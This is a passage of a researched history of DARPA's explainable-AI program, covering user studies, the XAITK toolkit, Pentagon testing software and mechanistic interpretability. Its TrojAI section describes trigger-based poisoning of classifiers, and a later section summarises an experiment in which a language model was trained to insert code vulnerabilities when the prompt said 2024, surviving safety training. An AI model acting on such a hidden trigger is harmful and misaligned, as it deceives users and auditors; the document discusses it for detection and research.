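For the final study, the team recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II. Participants played a small custom version of the game and chose when to let an agent help. The researchers recorded how well they played alone, with the agent before any explanation, and with the agent after using the explanation system. Explanations improved both the participants' mental models and their joint performance with the agent. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

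The participants learned to use the agent when it would do well and to work around its faults. One version of the agent stopped fighting if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter.

The researchers had planted these faults, and the agent performed poorly in about a third of the rounds. This gave people a strong reason to study the agent, but it also made the explanations unusually useful. A planted fault follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence, whereas the team's earlier Amidar agent had failed in altered situations without following any general rule. Explanations might be much less useful for faults of that kind.

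Participants also saw the explanations last, when they had the most practice. An experimenter taught them to use the interface, took them through each explanation, and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Some of the improvement may have come from this practice and teaching. Testing that would require another group that got the same amount of both without the explanations.

Even with this help, some people kept mistaken beliefs about the agent. After a few failures, several decided that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the agent as if it were a person, such as by saying it was scared of large enemies. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent agent might make a better teammate than a more capable one, since people would need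 less explanation to predict it.

### First impressions and too much trust

In 2021, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues on UT Dallas's team, including the university's Vibhav Gogate, studied how people form first impressions of a system. Participants used a system that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Some started with rules the system was good at checking, and others with rules it checked poorly.

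People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do, so the group that made more errors had the more accurate idea of its abilities. This doesn't fit well with the IHMC team's hypothesis that a better mental model should lead to better performance. A person can know roughly how good a system is and still fail to check a particular wrong answer.

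Texas A&M's team studied over-reliance on systems that detect fake news. Sina Mohseni and colleagues built a news-reviewing website with several AI assistants and tested it on crowd workers. They found that explanations helped people understand the assistants and adjust their trust to the assistants' limitations. This is a better result than the simple rise in trust in UCLA's experiment with the bottle-opening robot.

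### Helping novices and hurting experts

In Oregon State's and Charles River's studies, people could examine a game after it had stopped. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that appear while a person is busy with the task. The researchers were at Georgia Tech and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the US Air Force funded the work.

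In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person and a robot worked together on a house made of 89 pieces. Both could collect materials, but only the person could build. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. The screen showed either no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or the decision trees with the active branches highlighted.

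In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of display and answered questions every two minutes. The explanations made no significant difference to how well people knew what was happening, which they could already see on the screen. The explanations did help them understand the robot's decisions and predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, people played alongside the robot. Novices did better with explanations, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. Paleja and colleagues concluded that the experts lost more by paying attention to explanations than they gained by understanding the robot better.

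These explanations were completely faithful, because the trees on the screen were the rules the robot followed. The experts' loss can't have come from a misleading explanation, so a more accurate explanation method would not solve the problem by itself. The loss does fit DARPA's warning about mental effort. For an operator directing a drone, it may be safer to save detailed explanations for the after-action review, as DARPA had originally planned. But Minecraft players are only a rough stand-in for military operators, and an expert at a game may not need the help that an expert facing a new kind of vehicle would.

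In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared people who enjoy hard thinking with people who don't. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort, according to their research group's summary, CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025). Users' prior knowledge of a task may be a better guide to which explanations will help them than whether they enjoy hard thinking.

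### What happened to the measures

Two years after the program ended, the IHMC team published its measures in the journal article *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). The article gives the questionnaires in enough detail for others to use them directly. For mental models and performance, it describes the strengths and weaknesses of several methods and leaves the choice to the researcher. This is sensible, since the right test depends on the task, but it also makes satisfaction much easier to measure than understanding.

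Other researchers took up the questionnaires. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists the IHMC team's satisfaction scale, trust scale and curiosity checklist among its measures. *How well can a large language model explain business processes as perceived by users?* (2024) introduces a new scale for a language model's explanations, based partly on the team's distinction between goodness and satisfaction. The new scale keeps qualities such as completeness but leaves out the feeling of satisfaction, on the grounds that it is not a property of the explanation itself.

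*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) provides direct evidence that people's satisfaction with an explanation can mislead. In the study, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their state pensions to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third of the participants also got useful explanations that reflected how the best age is calculated, a third got text that sounded like an explanation but added no information, and a third got neither. They then tried ten new cases without help.

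People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than those who had received empty ones, and the empty explanations were no better than none. The satisfaction ratings did not reflect this difference, because people found both kinds equally satisfying.

The advantage over having no explanation was less certain. The group with useful explanations earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than the group with none, but the difference in their average errors fell just short of significance. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, for a pension calculator, so we can learn more from the experiment about questionnaires than about any method for explaining neural networks. Their satisfaction questions were similar to the IHMC team's but focused more narrowly on whether users felt satisfied. The IHMC team's full scale also covers whether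 an explanation helps the user judge when to trust the system, and it might have done better.

Most researchers don't test their explanations on people at all. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 126, or 0.7%, that had validated their methods with people. The team had expected 30% or 40%. It filtered the papers by keywords such as "user interview" before reading the remaining ones by hand, so it may have missed some experiments described in other terms. But it would have had to miss thousands for the true share to be anywhere near what it expected. Some of the papers may also have been about mathematical properties or tools for developers, where testing on end users matters less.

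DARPA's requirement that every developer team run user studies was unusual, and the field as a whole did not adopt it. The program showed that such studies were possible on a large scale, but also that they take a lot of work, since a useful study needs a suitable task, participants who resemble the real users and a fair comparison group.

### Relying on a language model's explanations

Language models make it more important to distinguish users' satisfaction with an explanation from their understanding, because these models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. With earlier systems, a strange heat map or an awkward sentence often revealed a mistake, but a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer that read as well as those for a right one.

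In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to rely on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. This falls short of what DARPA meant by appropriate trust. The same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

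Kim and her colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources, which let them check a claim for themselves, or when the explanation contained an inconsistency, which gave them a reason to doubt it. Training a model to write smoother explanations could therefore remove one of the few signs that an answer needs checking.

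## What became of the toolkit and of the program's aims in government?

The software library that DARPA had promised for the end of the program became the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Kitware, a New York software company that had been on Berkeley's team, assembled it. Kitware says it built the first version in a one-year follow-on to the main program.

According to XAITK's website, the toolkit consists of a searchable catalogue of independent contributions from the teams and a common software framework, which became a package called XAITK-Saliency.

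### The catalogue

XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists 33 separate contributions. Twenty-one have the tag "analytics", six have "autonomy", and three of these have both. The other nine have neither, mostly because they are general methods, such as the psychology team's questionnaires.

The entries vary widely. Some are data sets, such as Berkeley's VQA-X, and some are code libraries, such as the one for UT Dallas's cutset networks. Others are demonstrations, including an SRI system that outlines brain tumours in scans and explains its prediction of the patient's life expectancy. The toolkit also includes a paper on running user studies remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic and a "Stakeholder Playbook" that lists what contracting officers, trainers, policy makers and others need from an explanation.

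The toolkit is a useful record of the program, but it falls short of the library of modules DARPA had described. The contributions have their own licences and were not built to fit together, so a developer can't assume that the Rutgers method for choosing examples will work with Oregon State's interface. Whether an entry still runs depends largely on the team that contributed it.

The catalogue also has no entry for Network Dissection, for switching units off in picture generators, or for the 2020 method of rewriting a generator's weights. The BBN team's entry covers its demonstration of recognising a new object from one example. Later researchers therefore learned of some of the work they developed furthest from sources other than the catalogue.

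### Separating the masks from the scores

XAITK-Saliency is closer to what DARPA had promised. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, describe a design that separates altering the image from calculating the map. With the user's model in between, the process has three steps:

1. The package makes many altered copies of an image, for example by sliding a blank window across it or hiding random cells of a grid.
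2. The user's model processes every copy, and the program records the outputs.
3. A scoring component combines the outputs with the masks to make a saliency map.

The package needs only the model's outputs, so it doesn't matter how the model works or which programming library its developers used. Users can configure the steps separately or call a ready-made version that runs them all.

Suppose a tester has made 1,000 masked copies of a street scene. A classifier returns 1,000 scores for "bus", and the RISE component averages them as described earlier. To examine an object detector instead, the tester can keep the same masks and change only the scoring component. The 2023 version covered four tasks:

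| Task | What the scoring step uses | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | The class score with parts of the image hidden | Sliding window, or RISE |
| Object detection | How well the detector still finds the target object | D-RISE |
| Image retrieval | How much masking changes the numerical description used to compare images | Similarity Based Saliency Maps, from Kitware |
| Reinforcement learning | The squared change in the agent's outputs | Oregon State's method for Atari agents |

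The sliding window is older than the program, but the other four methods came from groups on its teams. The reuse of their procedures is documented, and it made methods from different teams available through one set of commands.

Grad-CAM was not included, because programming libraries differ in how they compute the gradients it needs. Kitware's *Getting Started with xaitk-saliency* adds that people testing a system may not have access to its internals, which is another reason to prefer black-box methods. The disadvantage of these methods is that they need more computation. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* warns that a reasonable map for a single image may take 1,000 or more runs of the model.

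### What the maps could tell a tester

Hu and his colleagues at Kitware illustrated the package's purpose with two imaginary aircraft detectors. One recognises wings and engines, while the other has learned to rely on the aircraft's shadow. Both might score equally well on test images that resemble the training data, but the second would fail when there were no shadows. A saliency map could reveal the difference before anyone used the detectors.

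They then compared two real detectors on VisDrone, a set of about 10,000 aerial images with more than 540,000 labelled boxes. TPH-YOLOv5 had an average precision of 30.8, and CenterNet had 25.9. On sample images, TPH-YOLOv5 seemed to find pedestrians by their heads and feet, while CenterNet seemed to rely more on their torsos.

The models differ in this respect, but a tester can't tell from that which one to choose. Heads and feet might be better evidence than torsos, or they might be more often hidden. Hu and colleagues left open whether any measure of a map's quality could predict how well a model would do on new data. One could settle the question for these detectors by testing them on pictures of partly hidden pedestrians.

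Their other example was surveillance systems that track a person across cameras and may confuse two people who look alike. The researchers used features from existing tracking models to train a small classifier to tell the two apart, then mapped which parts of the images it relied on. The maps highlighted differences such as a shirt logo or shoe colour, which an operator could check. But the maps explain the new classifier, so they don't show why the original tracking system confused the two people.

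### Is anyone still maintaining it?

Kitware continued to develop XAITK-Saliency well after the DARPA program ended. RepositoryStats' *XAITK / xaitk-saliency* dates the code repository to 26 April 2021 and counts 561 sets of changes by March 2025, the latest made two days before the count. Kitware's *Release Notes* list 19 versions, from 0.2.0 to 0.13.0. By April 2026, Anaconda's *xaitk-saliency* page offered version 0.14.2. DepScope's *xaitk-saliency* page appears to date that version to 10 February 2026, but DepScope is an automated index, so the exact day is uncertain.

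Kitware was still advertising the toolkit in July 2026. Its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* page presents the toolkit alongside newer software, still in development, for evaluating generative AI.

The package has few followers for software with five years of development. In March 2025, 85 people had starred it on GitHub, which hosts the code, and 25 had made their own copies of the repository. These numbers are a poor guide to use inside government, where people may install software without leaving a public trace, but they don't suggest wide adoption among developers elsewhere.

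### The Pentagon's testing software

The toolkit survived mainly because of government contracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that develops software for testing AI systems. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* states that XAITK moved out of the XAI program and is now one of the company's two contributions to JATIC. The other tests how well image models handle changes such as a different sensor.

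Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for the second phase of this work, covering both toolkits. An earlier $1.7 million Pentagon contract had paid for open-source software to test computer vision models.

Joining JATIC required adapting XAITK to MAITE, the rules that JATIC's tools share for exchanging models and data. XAITK's *JATIC* documentation describes two ways to do this for object detection: replacing the toolkit's existing interface, or writing a wrapper that translates between that interface and MAITE. Kitware now publishes a separate extension that lets people run XAITK-Saliency on MAITE models and data, and the extension's documentation acknowledges a CDAO contract. OpenTeams, another software company, includes XAITK among the JATIC tools in its testing package, checkmaite.

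According to XAITK's *AUKUS Container* page, a user of testing tools also asked for a self-contained program that would take an image, save the saliency maps and shut down. Kitware's developers built it and named it after AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The name suggests who the software was for, but it doesn't establish that any of the three governments uses it. The contracts also don't show that a saliency map has ever changed a decision about whether to field a system.

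JATIC is not aimed at end users, whom the XAI program was mainly meant to help. XAITK's code repository describes XAITK-Saliency as a tool for data scientists and developers. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) says that the office focuses on working-level testers, including those with no expertise in AI. Such a tester somewhat resembles the test operator in DARPA's original call, but JATIC offers much less to the analyst who has to judge one recommendation at a time.

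Convenience also influenced the choice of method more than the program's user studies did. Kitware now describes XAITK simply as a platform for saliency maps. There was stronger evidence that Oregon State's after-action review helped people find an agent's flaws, but it remains a separate entry in the catalogue. Software that makes saliency maps by masking parts of an image can run on any image model, whereas a review needs a trained person, suitable explanations and time.

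The US Army sponsored work on a broader kind of tool. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes a project with Kitware to build reusable software for explaining and displaying an AI agent's decisions. The project explicitly builds on both the XAI program and XAITK. The software's users would be people evaluating their own AI agents in particular environments, such as military operations that combine land, air and other forces.

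### Finding poisoned classifiers

Another line of work went to the intelligence agencies' research organisation, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Its TrojAI program looks for hidden faults that an attacker has put into an AI system. An attacker might poison a classifier's training so that it works normally on most images but gives a wrong answer whenever it sees a certain pattern, called a trigger. Ordinary testing can miss this because the test images probably don't contain the trigger. TrojAI aims to detect such faults in a finished system before deployment, according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

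Carnegie Mellon's XAI team built an interactive tool that helped a person look for signs of poisoning and check whether a suspicious pattern affected the classifier. In his July 2021 slides, Turek described the work as a collaboration between XAI and TrojAI. He claimed that, "as of Sept 2020", a person using the tool did better than automated systems working alone. He gave no figures and did not say how much expertise the person had, so his claim is not enough to compare the tool with later detectors.

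The team also found that someone could exploit a poisoned classifier without knowing the attacker's exact trigger, so a poisoned model is dangerous even if the original attacker never uses it. Turek recommended having automated systems sort through the models first and people make the final judgement.

The catalogue still lists a demonstration of the tool. The tool was useful to evaluators because it let them test a suspicion by experiment. An end user who sees one wrong answer would have little reason to suspect poisoning and no easy way to investigate it.

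### From explaining decisions to matching them

In the same 2021 talk, after presenting XAI, Turek turned to decisions with no agreed right answer, such as those in which every option causes harm. Appropriate trust is much harder to measure for these decisions, because researchers can't count how often users accept the system's correct answers.

Turek borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Several radiologists may outline the same brain tumour differently, so researchers can compare a program's outline with the whole range of expert outlines instead of choosing one as correct. To assess decisions, researchers would give the same scenarios to a group of trusted people and to the system being tested. A program would then infer from the responses which qualities guided each one's choices, and measure how close the system came to the group. In Turek's diagram, one decision-maker had an alignment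 of 0.83 and another 0.1.

In March 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program on this problem managed by Turek. It concentrated on medical triage, where experienced doctors may disagree about which casualty to treat first. The program is connected to XAI through Turek and a shared interest in trust, but it measures whether a system decides as trusted people would, not whether anyone can follow its reasons. Evaluators would use the measurements first, though the purpose was to let commanders and medics delegate decisions.

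A system can match a group of doctors in the test scenarios for the wrong reasons, just as Charles River's Amidar agent played well only in familiar situations. Agreement with the doctors is good evidence only if the test covers the situations where people will use the system.

### Interpretability returns to federal policy

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA was to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The plan's rationale was that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to rely on in defence.

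The passage does not mention the XAI program. In 2016, DARPA was worried about analysts and operators who didn't understand a system's recommendations, while the 2025 plan describes technologists who can't explain or predict what their own models do. Work on this newer problem serves developers and evaluators first.

DARPA and the NSF, two of the agencies named in the plan, sponsor AI Forge, a program that began in 2026. Sharing a sponsor with XAI is not evidence that AI Forge uses XAI's methods. The NSF had also been funding interpretability research separately, including the service that gives researchers remote access to large models through NNsight.

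DARPA's CLARA program, from February 2026, combines machine learning with logical reasoning. This approach resembles the interpretable models in DARPA's 2016 call, and especially UT Dallas's work on logic and probability. But researchers had been trying to combine learning and logic long before 2016, so the resemblance does not establish that CLARA descends from XAI. An evaluator can check a logical argument step by step, which is an advantage over a heat map. But the limits of the Dallas models also apply here. An end user may not be able to follow a long argument, and logic can't correct a neural network's mistakes.

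## What does today's interpretability research owe to other sources?

Most of the methods that AI companies use to study language models also developed outside the XAI program. This work is called mechanistic interpretability because it tries to identify the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour. Its main ideas came from AI companies and from academics who study language, although it resembles the MIT group's work for the BBN team, in which researchers also named parts of a network and switched them on and off.

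Some of the ideas are much older than the DARPA program. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, traces the study of what neurons represent back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. Gunning's 2017 slides describe image networks as having simple shapes in the first layers and complex structures in later ones, which matches what Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had reported in 2014.

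### Feature visualisation and circuits

Network Dissection can only match a unit to concepts that people have already labelled. Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues at Google advanced in 2017, makes a picture of what the unit responds to. A program starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. A unit that responds to dogs' snouts might produce a picture full of snouts. The method doesn't need a list of concepts, but a person still has to interpret the picture.

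Olah then moved to OpenAI, where he and others published a series of articles on circuits between March 2020 and April 2021. A circuit is a group of units and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a recognisable step. In one circuit, a car detector received positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its area and from wheel detectors in the lower part. Network Dissection could have labelled the unit "car", but the circuit also shows how the network combines simpler features to detect cars.

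Several of these researchers later moved to Anthropic and applied the idea to language models. Given the text "A B A B A", a model can predict "B" using two attention components, called heads, that work together. One head records at each position which token came just before it. The other, called an induction head, finds a token that followed an earlier "A" and copies it.

### Probing

Researchers in language processing had been examining networks' internals since about 2016 by training probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a layer's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a word is a noun. If its predictions are accurate on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

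A probe may find information that the network does not use. A powerful probe can also learn the task by itself, and some early probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by comparing probes with better baselines, limiting the probes' complexity, and removing the information to see whether the network's output changed.

Probing is still common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, found that probing and behavioural tests were the two most frequent approaches even among the 140 papers it classed as mechanistic.

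### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers proposed an explanation for units that respond to several unrelated things. According to their superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features if these are rarely active together. Let the directions be

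a = (1, 0), b = (−½, ½√3), c = (−½, −½√3)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature a is active, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for a and −½ for each of the others, so the layer reads all three features correctly. If a and b are both active, the activations add up to (½, ½√3) and the totals are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore saves space but causes errors when too many features are active at once.

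A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations x. It computes a strength fᵢ for each of many features, none of them negative, and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction of length 1. A common version is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes using many features. But this penalty can produce misleading features. Suppose a and b often occur together. Rebuilding (½, ½√3) from both takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing in that direction takes 1. The autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for the combination even if the network uses a and b separately.

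Barez and colleagues trace these methods to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. Known problems include features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that differ when training starts from different random numbers.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing method connects such features into a graph. The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that computes with sparse features, then calculated how the features active on one prompt affected each other and the answer. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had Texas features between the Dallas and Austin features. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step on that prompt,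 although the trained replacement only approximates the original model.

### How "mechanistic" came to mean a community

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" that does not mention DARPA. They found that researchers used the term in four ways. In its strictest technical sense, it means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. More loosely, it means any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to a particular community, or to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

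Whether the program's work seems to belong to today's interpretability research depends on which meaning of the term is used. *GAN Dissection* fits the strict technical meaning fairly well, because its researchers changed units inside a network and measured the effect, while RISE doesn't fit because it changes only the input. Both came from outside the community that later used the term.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers were beginning to distrust. At the time, machine learning research was mostly about images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at a major machine learning conference in 2020 mentioned the main computer vision conference as mentioned any of the main language conferences. Looking for circuits was a departure from earlier work in computer vision. But when Olah's group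 and its followers turned to language models, they entered a field where others had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years.

The two communities hardly knew each other. Specialists in language processing had held a workshop on interpretability since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field and were worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. When they began submitting papers to conferences, established researchers complained that they were reinventing existing methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts the dispute and the newcomers' defence that their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

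The treatment of ROME shows how arbitrary the boundary became. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but did not count the paper itself as mechanistic. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, as causal tracing does. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The XAI program therefore deserves some credit for ROME, but not for inventing activation patching, which is now a standard tool.

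Some researchers have since tried to make the term more precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would reserve it for explanations that, among other things, concern causal mechanisms and can be proved false. Barez and colleagues require a study to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. Both definitions exclude a heat map that only shows which parts of an input a model seems to use, but they would include some of the program's experiments.

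The funding also came largely from other sources. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic employed many of the leading researchers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had granted millions of dollars. Some of that money went to David Bau's work on ROME and NNsight.

Bau is the clearest personal link between the program and the newer community. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he helped organise a series of mechanistic interpretability workshops in New England. People on the forums had also heard of the XAI program. A short LessWrong post, *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, links to the funding call and quotes the program's plans for a toolkit, but this doesn't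 show that anyone used the results.

### What two surveys cite

Citations are a rough check on this history. The opening chapters of the survey by Barez and colleagues cite ROME as an example of safety work that needs fine-grained control over a model's knowledge. Their history of the field covers probing, feature visualisation, circuits and the dispute over attention, but does not mention Grad-CAM, RISE or Network Dissection. It also compares today's circuits with earlier attempts to extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks. Oregon State's team extracted such machines from Atari agents, but the survey cites papers from 1992 and 1996 instead.

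The program is more visible in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, by Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025). They cite Gunning and Aha twice in their opening chapters, once for the general effort to develop explanation techniques and once for the definition of explainable AI as "the research area dedicated to explaining an AI model's predictions". This is narrower than the DARPA definition Gunning and Aha gave, which also required a system to convey its strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. The review also describes Grad-CAM, RISE, D-RISE and Network Dissection, but only RISE and D-RISE came out of the program.

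Explainable AI researchers cite the program mainly for a definition and a set of methods, while mechanistic interpretability researchers cite one late paper that the program partly funded. Two other 2026 papers fit this pattern. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for the field to change direction, but it cites the program's retrospective and the psychology team's article on measures. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods, so research on these methods is still active.

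This comparison is small and relies mostly on opening chapters, where surveys cite the work they treat as fundamental. A later technical chapter might cite a team's method for a narrower purpose. Authors also cite papers they never used and borrow ideas without knowing where they came from. Searching by surname can mislead too. For example, "Bau et al., 2019" in *Mechanistic?* refers to Anthony Bau's work on translation networks, not David Bau's work.

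### Explanations for whom?

Researchers in the two fields also had different users in mind. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA called its program "explainable" rather than "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and because the program drew on the psychology of explanation. A graph of hundreds of features might help a researcher who can spend days investigating a model, but it would be little help to an intelligence analyst who has to judge one recommendation, often quickly.

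Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what such a researcher might want. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Later work found that a simple probe could detect the trigger from the model's activations. The probe scored above 99% on a measure called AUROC, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. An auditor could use the probe as a warning, but it doesn't repair the model, and a programmer using the model would see only the code.

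In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) think safety requires this kind of research. They argue that explainable AI splits a system into separate problems and so fails to show how the whole system works. That is a fair criticism of a heat map for one photograph. But understanding a whole system is a different goal from helping someone decide whether to accept one of its outputs, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

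The division is not complete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that opacity prevents the use of AI where the law requires decisions to be explainable, which affects the people subject to those decisions. Paterakis and colleagues collected 112 questions that different users might ask and proposed that a language model adapt the explanations to each user's expertise. Much of explainable AI, however, has neglected the users DARPA cared about. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues that the field's methods still favour developers' perspective over other users'.

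### Judging interpretability by its uses

Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. DARPA's psychology team similarly assumed that users with a better mental model of a system would perform better, but it had at least proposed measuring each step.

Doubts about mechanistic interpretability grew in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful requests. In April, Amodei still called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. Nanda himself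 came to think the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, according to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin.

In December 2025, Nanda's team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They should measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. For example, researchers might train a model to conceal a fact and count how often each method uncovers it. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if these fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still described the goal as reconstructing the circuits behind a model's behaviour,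 while *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) organised its survey around what researchers can do with a mechanism once they find it.

Critics doubted that usefulness was a good guide to research. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, so demanding a practical purpose in advance might rule out the most important work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers will work on improving a score instead of trying to understand. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but notes that a proxy task may drift further from the real goal the more researchers optimise for it.

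DARPA had also insisted on practical tests, but there is no sign that Nanda's team took the idea from the program. The team's summary presents the change as its own decision over the previous year and does not mention DARPA's results. The tests also differ. DARPA measured how well people worked with a system, while a proxy task can be scored without any end user.

The program's experience is still relevant to choosing proxy tasks. When researchers train a model to conceal a fact, that fact is a planted fault, like those in Charles River's StarCraft agent, and the researchers know what they are looking for. A method that finds the concealed fact may do much worse on a problem that arose by accident during training.
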